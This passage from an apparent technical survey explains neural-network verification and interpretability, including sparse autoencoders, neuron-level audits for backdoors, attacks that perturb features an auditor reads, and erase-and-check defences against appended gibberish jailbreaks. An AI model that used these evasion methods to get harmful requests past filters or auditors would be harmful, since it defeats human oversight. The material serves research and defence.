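Longer time limits for verification bring little benefit. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours, and the same networks still offered the best trade-offs. They recommend training networks that can be verified quickly instead of spending more time on the last few proofs.

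## What makes a network analyzable

A network is analyzable if people can predict its behaviour on new inputs from a short, faithful description of how it works. This is easy to confuse with having published weights, having explanations of single answers, or being verifiable. For example, a program can check the networks that certified training produces, but nobody can explain how they work.

### What analyzability is not

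Anyone can download the 124 million weights of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and run the model on a sentence to see what it does, but they can't predict from the weights alone what it will do with the next sentence.

An exact explanation of a single answer can still leave the network's mechanism unknown. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes explanations that come with a proof, each consisting of a set of pixels that is enough to fix the label. As long as those pixels keep their values, no change to the others within the perturbation set can alter the network's answer. The method produced such explanations for a type of deep network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. But each explanation covers only one image, and the next image needs a new calculation. The same answer may also have several correct explanations. In one of the paper's small examples, fixing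 the second and third inputs guarantees the label, and so does fixing only the first.

Verifying a property of a network doesn't show how the network works, and knowing how it works doesn't always make its properties practical to verify. For example, if a network encodes a logical formula, the formula describes the network completely, so anyone can predict its output for a given input. But deciding whether some input makes the formula true may take too long to be practical.

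| System | Weights published | Single answers explained | Useful properties provable | Mechanism understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| A lender's private model that lists the reasons for each refusal | No | Yes | No | No |
| A company's private image classifier with certified training | No | No | Yes | No |
| A private network that encodes a very hard formula | No | Yes | No | Yes |

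The last system has explanations as well as a known mechanism because anyone who understands how a system works can also explain its answers.

### Why analyzability might bring security

OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, which presents a way to picture what groups of neurons respond to, compares auditing a network with auditing software. Engineers can review the paths through a critical program, or even verify it formally, but they have much less ability to do this with a network. If someone could turn a network into a short description, people could check the description instead, much as Anderson wanted them to check a small reference monitor. This argument has three premises:

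1. People can extract a short description of the network's mechanism.
2. The description stays faithful when an attacker chooses the input.
3. The description is precise enough to support a proof about the network.

Partial understanding of a network also helps attackers, and a defender who finds a flaw still has to remove it. OpenAI's researchers found that an image classifier used noodles as evidence that a pan was a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan fooled the classifier 45% of the time, and some other attacks that people designed this way worked 93% of the time.

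### Superposition

The obvious way to describe a network is to find out what each neuron responds to, but early attempts were discouraging. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in image classifiers seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to have several unrelated meanings. One much-discussed example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

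The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a combination of neuron values. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. The two neurons' values are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and each concept has its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. The strength of a concept is how far the point lies in that concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for the two neighbouring concepts and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a suitable negative constant and then applying a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero.

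Superposition can cause errors when two concepts are active together. If "dog" and "heart" are 144 degrees apart and both have strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for "apple", which lies halfway between them, is 0.62. The network then responds as if "apple" were present. Superposition works only if concepts that interfere rarely occur together. That may be true of ordinary text, but an attacker can write text that combines them.

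### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are combinations of neurons, a second network might be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes the list h of values at some point inside a language model, computes a much longer list of features, and tries to rebuild h from them:

features = φ(W₁h + b₁), copy of h = W₂ × features + b₂,

where φ is a ReLU or a similar function. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalizes active features, so only a few features are active on any input. One autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 values into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a typical word. Another language model then writes a label for each feature by summarizing the inputs that activate it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a very small language model.

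Confidence in the method later fell. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams extracted different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a more awkward finding, that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights get interpretability scores similar to those trained on real ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a readable label is weak evidence that a feature belongs to a learned mechanism.

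### Networks trained with few weights

Builders can also make a network simpler during training. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of code needs a single or a double closing quotation mark, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't require. The remaining parts, called a circuit, were enough to do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and people could follow them connection by connection.

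One circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail, and it did. Analyzability requires being able to predict in this way, from a description of the mechanism, how a model will behave on inputs chosen to cause trouble.

Models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to understand but less capable, a trade-off similar to that in certified training. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

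### Are single neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that ordinary networks are much easier to read than the theory of superposition suggests. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, reinterprets the neuron that reacts to cats and cars. The neuron also reacts to foxes' faces and pointed flames, and Cammarata thinks it detects V shapes. In his view, most neurons that seem polysemantic began with one meaning and gained related ones. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

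Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and methods.

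Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines "single meaning" too loosely (IBTimes UK: *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*). Someone who looks hard enough can find a phrase that fits almost any set of examples, so a better test is whether the phrase predicts new ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, tests descriptions partly by using them to predict when a neuron will fire. It concludes that neurons are predictable as well as easy to describe.

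Two other groups reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description in terms of neurons needs no more active parts than one in terms of autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Its inputs look unrelated, but its contribution is the same. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that a neuron always has the same meaning, because it could contribute different concepts at different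 times.

Even if every neuron in a network were labeled correctly, the description would be long. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, slightly more than the number of instructions in GCOS III, an operating system that Anderson considered too large to analyze fully. The labels would also leave out how the neurons interact.

Larger models don't seem to be easier to analyze. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token (a word or part of a word) in 23 open models to limit the rise in prediction loss to 2.9%. The share fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons, so a full account of what it does with a single token would be much longer.

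The unexplained remainder also matters more for security than for science. If 2% of the poles in a network with a million neurons have no explanation, that leaves 40,000 places that might contain a backdoor. Even understanding every neuron may not be enough. Nanda gives the whimsical example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world.

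Auditors can use neurons to look for hidden behaviours in a retrained model if they have a copy of the original. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared retrained models with the originals, neuron by neuron, and used the differences to find such behaviours, including backdoors. In their tests, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

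### Attacking the description

A description that is accurate on ordinary text can fail on text from an attacker. Ladner and Althoff studied what would happen if a safety auditor read a model's features to decide which requests to block. They tested autoencoders for five open models, along with transcoders, which copy a layer's calculation instead of the values at one point.

The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with several meanings in each, and reworded the text before it in three ways. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym, the next did so for all the main words, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. For each sentence, they recorded the model's internal values at the chosen word under every rewording and found the smallest box containing them all. An attack then searched the box for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features.

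The table shows approximately how many features stayed in the top 20, calculated from their overlap scores for the autoencoders, averaged over each model's layers.

| Model | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 7 |

The damage varied with the layer. In GPT-2's worst layer, only about 2 of the 20 features survived the strongest rewording.

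These counts describe the worst point in each box, which may not correspond to any real sentence, as in the safeNLP benchmark. Ladner and Althoff's main example is a request asking how "someone" could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" helps define the box. An attack then finds a point inside the box where all four biological features drop out of the eight strongest. This shows that the description is fragile near the sentence, but not that typing "somebody" would get the request past an auditor.

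Stability would not be enough anyway. An autoencoder that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable and useless, like the classifier that answers "cat" to every picture. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the autoencoder to be faithful, which means that for every h in the box,

no value in the copy of h differs from the true value by more than δ.

A zonotope-based verifier computes an upper bound on the smallest valid δ, and an attack finds errors that give a lower bound. The process took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Both bounds rose in GPT-2's later layers, which shows that the descriptions become less faithful there and that the growing error isn't just a result of loose bounds.

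They then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a loss that penalizes the size of the whole set of possible errors. The certified error fell by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14, which should make the description easier to read. But the retrained autoencoder copied unaltered sentences slightly less well, and its certified error was still large, with a median of about 50, even though half the boxes extended no more than 0.69 from their centre in any direction. On very small boxes of radius 0.01, retraining nearly tripled the certified error.

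The features improved much less. The verifier could prove that 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would stay in the top 20 throughout the box, but it couldn't prove this for the rest. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the versions in which one word is replaced by a synonym. A faithful description should change when the model's behavior does, so the low overlap doesn't by itself show that the autoencoder is wrong. Either way, an auditor can't base a dependable rule for blocking requests on these features.

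Each of these guarantees applies to a single layer. They would cover the whole model only if the set of values leaving each layer fit inside the set checked for the next one. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the checked set is about five times too small. Even a faithful autoencoder might also have no feature for a dangerous concept, so an auditor would never see that concept.

Reading neurons directly avoids copying errors, since the neurons are part of the model. But a label based on ordinary text may still be wrong for hostile text.

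Attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words the model draws on, raise the same problem. Researchers had described two heads in GPT-2's first layer as having the same role, finding the earlier copy of a repeated name. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked both heads on 60 sentences while allowing every number that represents a word to change by up to 0.0005. They proved that one head would keep the same main target in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

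Part of the difference was visible without any changes, because the weaker head showed the expected behaviour in only 36 of the sentences. A missing certificate also doesn't prove that its target would change. The allowed change is tiny, so a proof at this scale doesn't cover synonyms. By their estimate, even changes two to four times as large are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest real word.

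### Proofs that use an explanation

A good explanation of how a model works can shorten a proof about its performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this on a one-layer toy language model trained to output the largest number in a short list. The model attends more to larger numbers and outputs the number it attends to most.

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. Understanding the mechanism reduces the number of cases, because the way the model calculates attention makes the worst lists simple ones. A proof can therefore consider only lists with at most three different numbers. There are about 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three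 numbers, however long the list is.

Even shorter proofs replace the model's table of attention scores with a simple pattern, such as "the score rises steadily with the number", and a limit on how far the real scores differ from it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. A poor explanation lowers this bound but never makes it false. Gross and colleagues could therefore use the bound to grade explanations. They compared 102 ways of building a proof, on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and needed more understanding of the model. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

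The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors." Suppose a simple pattern matches a table of weights except for leftovers of up to 0.001 that follow no pattern. If the calculation adds 1,000 of these leftovers, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1, although with random signs the total would typically be about 0.03. The next step of the calculation multiplies this allowance by the leftovers from another table. After a few steps, the guaranteed accuracy may be close to zero even if the explanation is nearly right. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for a similar reason.

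Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates could be useful for grading explanations, but an attacker looks for the atypical inputs on which the errors reinforce one another.

Their model was also far simpler than a real language model, with only attention and none of the ReLU-like neurons that make up much of a real one. They made little progress in shortening the part of the proof that covers how the model turns the number it attends to into an output, and their proofs led to no new insight into the model. The proofs also guarantee only average accuracy. If a proof showed that the model was right on 95% of all lists, the model could still be wrong on up to 840,000 lists, and an attacker could choose any of them.

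### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits whose output provably stays within δ of the full network's output on every input in a region, which is closer to what security requires. To test a circuit, they join it to a copy of the full network, give both the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. The simplest test holds the parts outside the circuit constant. A stricter test lets them take any values they could have on inputs from the region.

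The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time. It leaves a part out if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit is still close enough to the whole network. In tests on standard image classifiers, this method produced circuits with guarantees, while tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by testing sample images.

A small example from their paper shows what these guarantees leave open. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six parts with the values

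x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six parts with ⊕, and since equal values cancel, its output is always x₂. A search that removes single parts might stop at the first three. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing the second and third together leaves x₂, which is correct by itself. The second and fourth parts also form a correct circuit, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The two circuits share no parts and suggest different mechanisms, yet both predict the output perfectly.

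For security, a correct prediction matters more than a unique explanation. As with SortNet's scores, a lead of more than 2δ in the circuit guarantees that the full network chooses the same label. But the verifier has to analyze the full network to establish δ, so the circuit doesn't yet avoid the limits of exact verification. Once proved, though, one circuit could be reused for several later questions about the same region. To guarantee that no single part can be removed, the search may also need a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of parts, or about a million for 1,000 parts.

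### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than its model must therefore be wrong on some inputs. This objection is stronger in security, because an attacker has a reason to look for those inputs. A readable model is its own description, so nobody has to extract a separate one or show that it matches the model.

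Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. The last rule predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences. She argued that readable models usually do as well as opaque ones when each input already has a clear meaning.

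The usual reply is that images and text are different. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognizes pigs, and no fully readable model writes text as well as a large language model. Rudin and her colleagues built image classifiers that justify an answer by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a particular bird. These explanations look readable, but a deep network computes how similar the parts are, in a way people can't read. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could exploit this step by adding faint computed noise that made such a classifier match a stored bird's head to a different part of the body.

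A readable model can also be easy to fool. A spammer can get past the spam filter that counts exclamation marks by deleting them. But because the model is readable, its designer can see exactly which inputs an attacker would need to change and replace those that are easy to fake with ones that are harder to fake. A conviction in court records, for example, is hard for a defendant to delete.

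## Certificates for language models

For an image, a certificate usually covers every picture whose pixel values differ from the original by at most ε. Text has no equally natural set of nearby inputs, and the networks that process it multiply uncertain values together, which makes their outputs hard to bound. Certificates for language models therefore cover narrow kinds of change to the text, and most apply to small models or to a filter in front of a large one.

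### Why text is harder than images

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257ⁿ possible texts of n tokens, or about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model and look at its answers might have to try every possible text.

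Even a small photograph has a far larger perturbation set than a text, but that set is easier to cover because its images fill a box, which bound propagation can handle in one calculation. Token substitutions don't fill a box, since nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". An attacker can also change the length of a text. Adding one word at the beginning shifts every later word, so the original and altered texts differ at almost every position.

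Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how far apart two texts are in meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" differ by one word, while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. An attacker writing a jailbreak also doesn't need to keep the change small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, note that a string of obvious gibberish, which may be longer than the request itself, can get a model to answer a dangerous request.

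### Why attention is hard to bound

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 entries in GPT-2. These entries can vary continuously, so a verifier can set a lower and upper bound on each one. The next steps are harder to verify.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which rely on attention. To process a token, attention computes a list of numbers called a query, and compares it with another list, called a key, for each token it can draw on. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores a₁, …, aₙ into weights,

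weight of token j = e^(aⱼ) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(aₙ)),

which are positive and add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of information from those tokens.

The layers in earlier sections multiply uncertain values only by fixed weights. Attention multiplies a query q by a key k, and both depend on the input. If each lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their product between −1 and 1. But if q and k are always equal, the product is a square, so it lies between 0 and 1.

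Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to tighten the limits on such products. For q and k between −1 and 1, two linear upper limits always hold:

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1. The limit on the left gives 3 there, and the limit on the right gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the true product is again −1, but the left limit is exact and the right one gives 3. An earlier method always used the left limit. Taking the smaller of the two at each point would be more precise, but the result would no longer be linear, and tracking both limits for every product would take exponentially more time in a deep network.

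Liu and colleagues write the smaller limit as

(1 + q − k) − max(0, 2(q − k)).

Replacing the ReLU in this expression with a line of slope α, as α-CROWN does, gives the bound 1 + (1 − 2α)(q − k). The bound is valid for any α from 0 to 1, so a computer can search for the best value.

Softmax causes a different kind of error. Suppose the weights on three words lie between 0.45 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.45, and between 0.2 and 0.3. A verifier that bounds each weight separately has to allow for a tie between the first two at 0.45. But the weights add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.2, so the first weight always exceeds the second by at least 0.1.

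Transformers also normalize their values by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation could be anything from 0.1 to 2, this division alone can make a result vary by a factor of 20.

In the study of GPT-2's attention heads described earlier, Zhang and colleagues use two facts that hold for every input. The softmax weights add up to 1, and no entry in a normalized list of d numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is about 28 for GPT-2. On a toy two-layer transformer with input changes of up to 0.1, using these facts reduced the average width of the output bounds from 2,767 to 8.9.

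### Choosing the set of texts

Researchers have defined the attacker's options in several ways, and each leads to a different guarantee.

| Input set | What the attacker may do | What a certificate guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions | Replace words with alternatives from a fixed list | Every combination gets the same label | Unlisted words, insertions and new word order |
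| Region around the embeddings | Change the numbers that represent the words by a limited amount | Every point in the region gets the same output | Words whose embeddings lie outside the region |
| Appended text | Add up to d tokens of any kind | If a filter flags the original request, the defence flags the longer version | Rewording and longer additions |

The first certificates for language models covered word substitutions. In 2019, two separate teams, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, used interval arithmetic to certify text classifiers against them. If a sentence has ten words and each has five options, including the original, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sentences. Testing them all at 100 a second would take about 27 hours, and with twenty such words it would take about 30,000 years.

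A verifier can instead find the smallest and largest value of each embedding entry among a word's five synonyms. With embeddings the size of GPT-2's, this gives 7,680 intervals for the ten words. Together the intervals form a box, and a single bound on the model's output over this box covers all 9.8 million sentences. A verifier from 2021 certified transformers against synonym attacks on long texts where testing every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

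As in the safeNLP benchmark, the box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, and these can make a proof fail. If embeddings had only two entries, with "film" at (0, 0) and "movie" at (1, 1), the box around them would include (1, 0), where an unrelated word might lie. Ladner and Althoff describe a tighter region, the convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains all of a word's synonyms. In this example, the hull is the line segment between the two points. It excludes (1, 0) but still contains (0.5, 0.5), which may not match any word.

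The synonym list can also be wrong. "Ill" is a synonym of "sick", but replacing "sick" with "ill" in "that film was sick" turns praise into nonsense. A long list includes replacements that should change the label, but a short one leaves out words an attacker could use.

### Erasing what an attacker appended

Kumar and colleagues defend against appended text without bounding anything inside a network. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To cover additions of up to d tokens, it does the following:

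1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version of it, and safe otherwise.

Suppose an attacker takes a request that the filter recognizes as harmful and appends 15 tokens of gibberish. With d = 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags it whichever tokens the attacker chose. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token endings, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all.

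The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. With Meta's language model Llama 2 as the filter, this was 92% on 520 prompts. A much smaller classifier, based on DistilBERT and trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test prompts. Without the erasing step, 20-token endings computed to fool the small classifier got every harmful prompt past it.

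Erase-and-check works better than a majority vote over shortened prompts because most of those prompts still contain some of the attacker's text, and erase-and-check needs the filter to recognize only one of them as harmful. However, it can raise false alarms on safe prompts. For example, erasing the end of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves "How do I build a bomb". Kumar and colleagues trained the small classifier to accept shortened safe prompts, but this can't help when the shortened version is itself a harmful request. With d = 20, the method still accepted 97% of safe test prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the small classifier.

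Defending against other attacks requires checking more shortened prompts. If the attacker can insert a block of text anywhere, the defender must try deleting every block of up to d tokens. If the extra tokens can be scattered, the defender must try deleting every set of up to d tokens, and there are 60,459 ways to delete one to six tokens from a 20-token prompt. With the small classifier, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version for appended text, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it has no guarantee.

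An attacker can get around the certificate by adding more than d tokens or by rewording the request. The 92% is an average over a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who finds one of the 8% that the filter misses doesn't need to append anything.

### Proofs for small transformers

Erase-and-check can use a filter of any size because it relies only on the filter's outputs. Methods that analyze the network's internals are limited to much smaller models.

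Liu and colleagues tested their bounds on ten classifiers that label text, such as restaurant reviews, as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 1,400 problems, the verifier searched for the largest change to one word's embedding that provably left the label the same.

With one layer, the new bounds did about as well as the earlier method. In the best cases, they certified changes 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did with six layers, and 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. The search for slopes did worse than the earlier method on only one problem. The eight ordinary transformers use a simplified normalization that doesn't compute the variance, so they avoid one of the steps that loosen bounds.

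*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to fairness, using zonotopes.

Another option is to change the model so that a solver can analyze it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes normalization from GPT-2 after training and replaces some of its attention heads with short programs. A solver then verifies a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, on a declared set of 1,280 prompts. The proof covers one small skill of an altered model, and the set is small enough to test every prompt directly.

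### The GPT-2 result is an estimate

Zhang and colleagues tried to certify a whole pretrained language model, the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and 12 layers. They asked whether its most likely next token stays the same when every entry of every embedding can change by up to ε. They tested 50 inputs at each of three values of ε, taking about 22 seconds per input.

| ε | Certified | Unchanged under attack |
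|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the network as a linear function near the input and add an allowance for its curvature. They do this only for the 20 most likely tokens, because computing gradients for all 50,257 would take too long. For the other tokens, they bound how far the values that feed into the last step can move. To set this bound, they run the model on 20 slightly changed inputs and double the largest movement they see.

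Doubling the largest effect found by random sampling doesn't prove an upper bound, because a computed change can have a far larger effect than random ones. Eight GPT-2 tokens have 6,144 embedding entries. In an equally weighted sum of that many values, the worst change shifts the total about 78 times as much as a typical random change of the same size.

The multiplier was originally 1.5, but an attack then changed the predicted token for two inputs that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues raised it to 2, which removed both false certificates and reduced the share certified at the largest ε from 54% to 40%. They found no further false certificates in 150 checks of GPT-2, but they had chosen the new multiplier to fit the results of such attacks, so the certificates are calibrated estimates.

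The paper nevertheless calls all its certificates sound, on the grounds that a valid formula for the curvature allowance exists and always gave a larger value than sampling did. But a larger, valid limit doesn't make a smaller estimate valid. On a four-layer toy transformer, the formula's allowance was between 75 and 2,000 times the sampled one, so using it on GPT-2 would probably leave very little certified. The results for attention heads in GPT-2's first layer don't have this problem, because their bounds involve no sampling.

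Even a real proof at these values of ε would cover only the original sentence because, as with the attention heads, the region around it is too small to contain any other. Running the model once already shows what it predicts for that sentence. Such a proof would be useful mainly against an attacker who could alter embeddings directly, or as a step towards proofs for larger regions.

Zhang and colleagues tried a region built from five paraphrases of a sentence, up to 3,500 times as wide as the small one. For this region, they tested only first-layer attention in BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million weights. They could certify that an attention head's main target stayed the same in 0% to 57% of cases, depending on the head and the sentences.

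Deployed models are far larger. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 1,400 times as many as this version of GPT-2. The time needed for checking can also grow much faster than the model. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, checking only the attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per input, compared with 22 seconds for the smaller model.

### Turning a transformer into an automaton

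Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine whose properties can be checked and compared with existing algorithms. The automaton has a fixed number of states, and each token moves it from one state to another with a certain weight. To compute its output for a text, one multiplies the weights along each possible path through the states and adds the products.

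The conversion first rewrites attention to process one token at a time and keep running totals for the weighted average. It then builds a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning and ending joined together.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text has an even number of quotation marks and 0 otherwise. The table then has only two distinct rows, one for beginnings with an even number of quotation marks and one for beginnings with an odd number, so a two-state automaton reproduces the model exactly. For a more complicated model, a standard matrix method keeps only the most important patterns in the table, which introduces an error that depends on how much it discards.

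The table is too large for any real vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Raising the limit to three tokens each would multiply this by about 2.5 billion. The conversion covers only transformers with a single layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on a real one.

A statistical test can also use samples of a model's output to judge whether the model behaves like a known automaton. The test adds up the differences between the probabilities that the model and the automaton assign to each possible text. If the total is 0.01, up to one in 200 of the model's answers could still be text that the automaton would never produce. An attacker would look for the prompts that lead to those answers.

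### From one token to a whole answer

A language model writes an answer by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A certificate for one token covers only one of these predictions. If the certified token is "I", the answer could still continue with "can't help with that" or "can help with that".

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) considers how to extend Levine and Feizi's voting method, which protects classifiers against poisoned training data, to models that write text. It explains why certificates for single tokens can't simply be combined into a certificate for the whole text. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, so it no longer applies if the attacker can change any of them.

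One solution is to certify the tokens in order. If the first token is the same for every input in the set, it is added to each input before the second token is certified, and the process repeats for each later token. This works only if the model always chooses its most likely token, but chatbots often choose partly at random. The guarantee also ends at the first token that can't be certified. If each step had an independent 98% chance of success, only about 2% of 200-token answers would be certified to the end. At 22 seconds per token, certifying a full answer would take 73 minutes.

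Requiring identical tokens is also too strict, since two answers can begin differently and be equally good. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* therefore introduces certificates that a poisoned model will not produce a particular harmful output. These can cover phrases and conversations as well as single tokens, which matters because even a short detail such as "2.2g" may take four tokens. But someone has to specify the harmful outputs in advance, and nobody has a formula that identifies every harmful answer a chatbot could write, so a verifier has no complete postcondition to check.

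## Securing a system around a model that cannot be verified

Engineers can prove properties of a system that contains a large language model, even though nobody can yet prove that the model will ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads. They assume that an attacker can make the model output anything, and put a small program between its outputs and the outside world. They then have to verify only that program, which can be simple enough to serve as a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. Control engineers used this approach long before language models existed.

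### A verified fallback for a learned controller

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, says control engineers have traditionally defined safety as staying inside a set of safe states. Learned controllers are difficult to verify against this standard. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, avoids this difficulty by using two controllers. A complex one normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over before the machine reaches a state from which it could no longer be kept safe. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a similar safeguard, called a shield, for controllers that learn by trial and error. The shield checks each action and replaces only the unsafe ones.

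Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall and chooses a new acceleration every half second. Full braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second, so a car moving at speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop. A state is safe if the distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/10.

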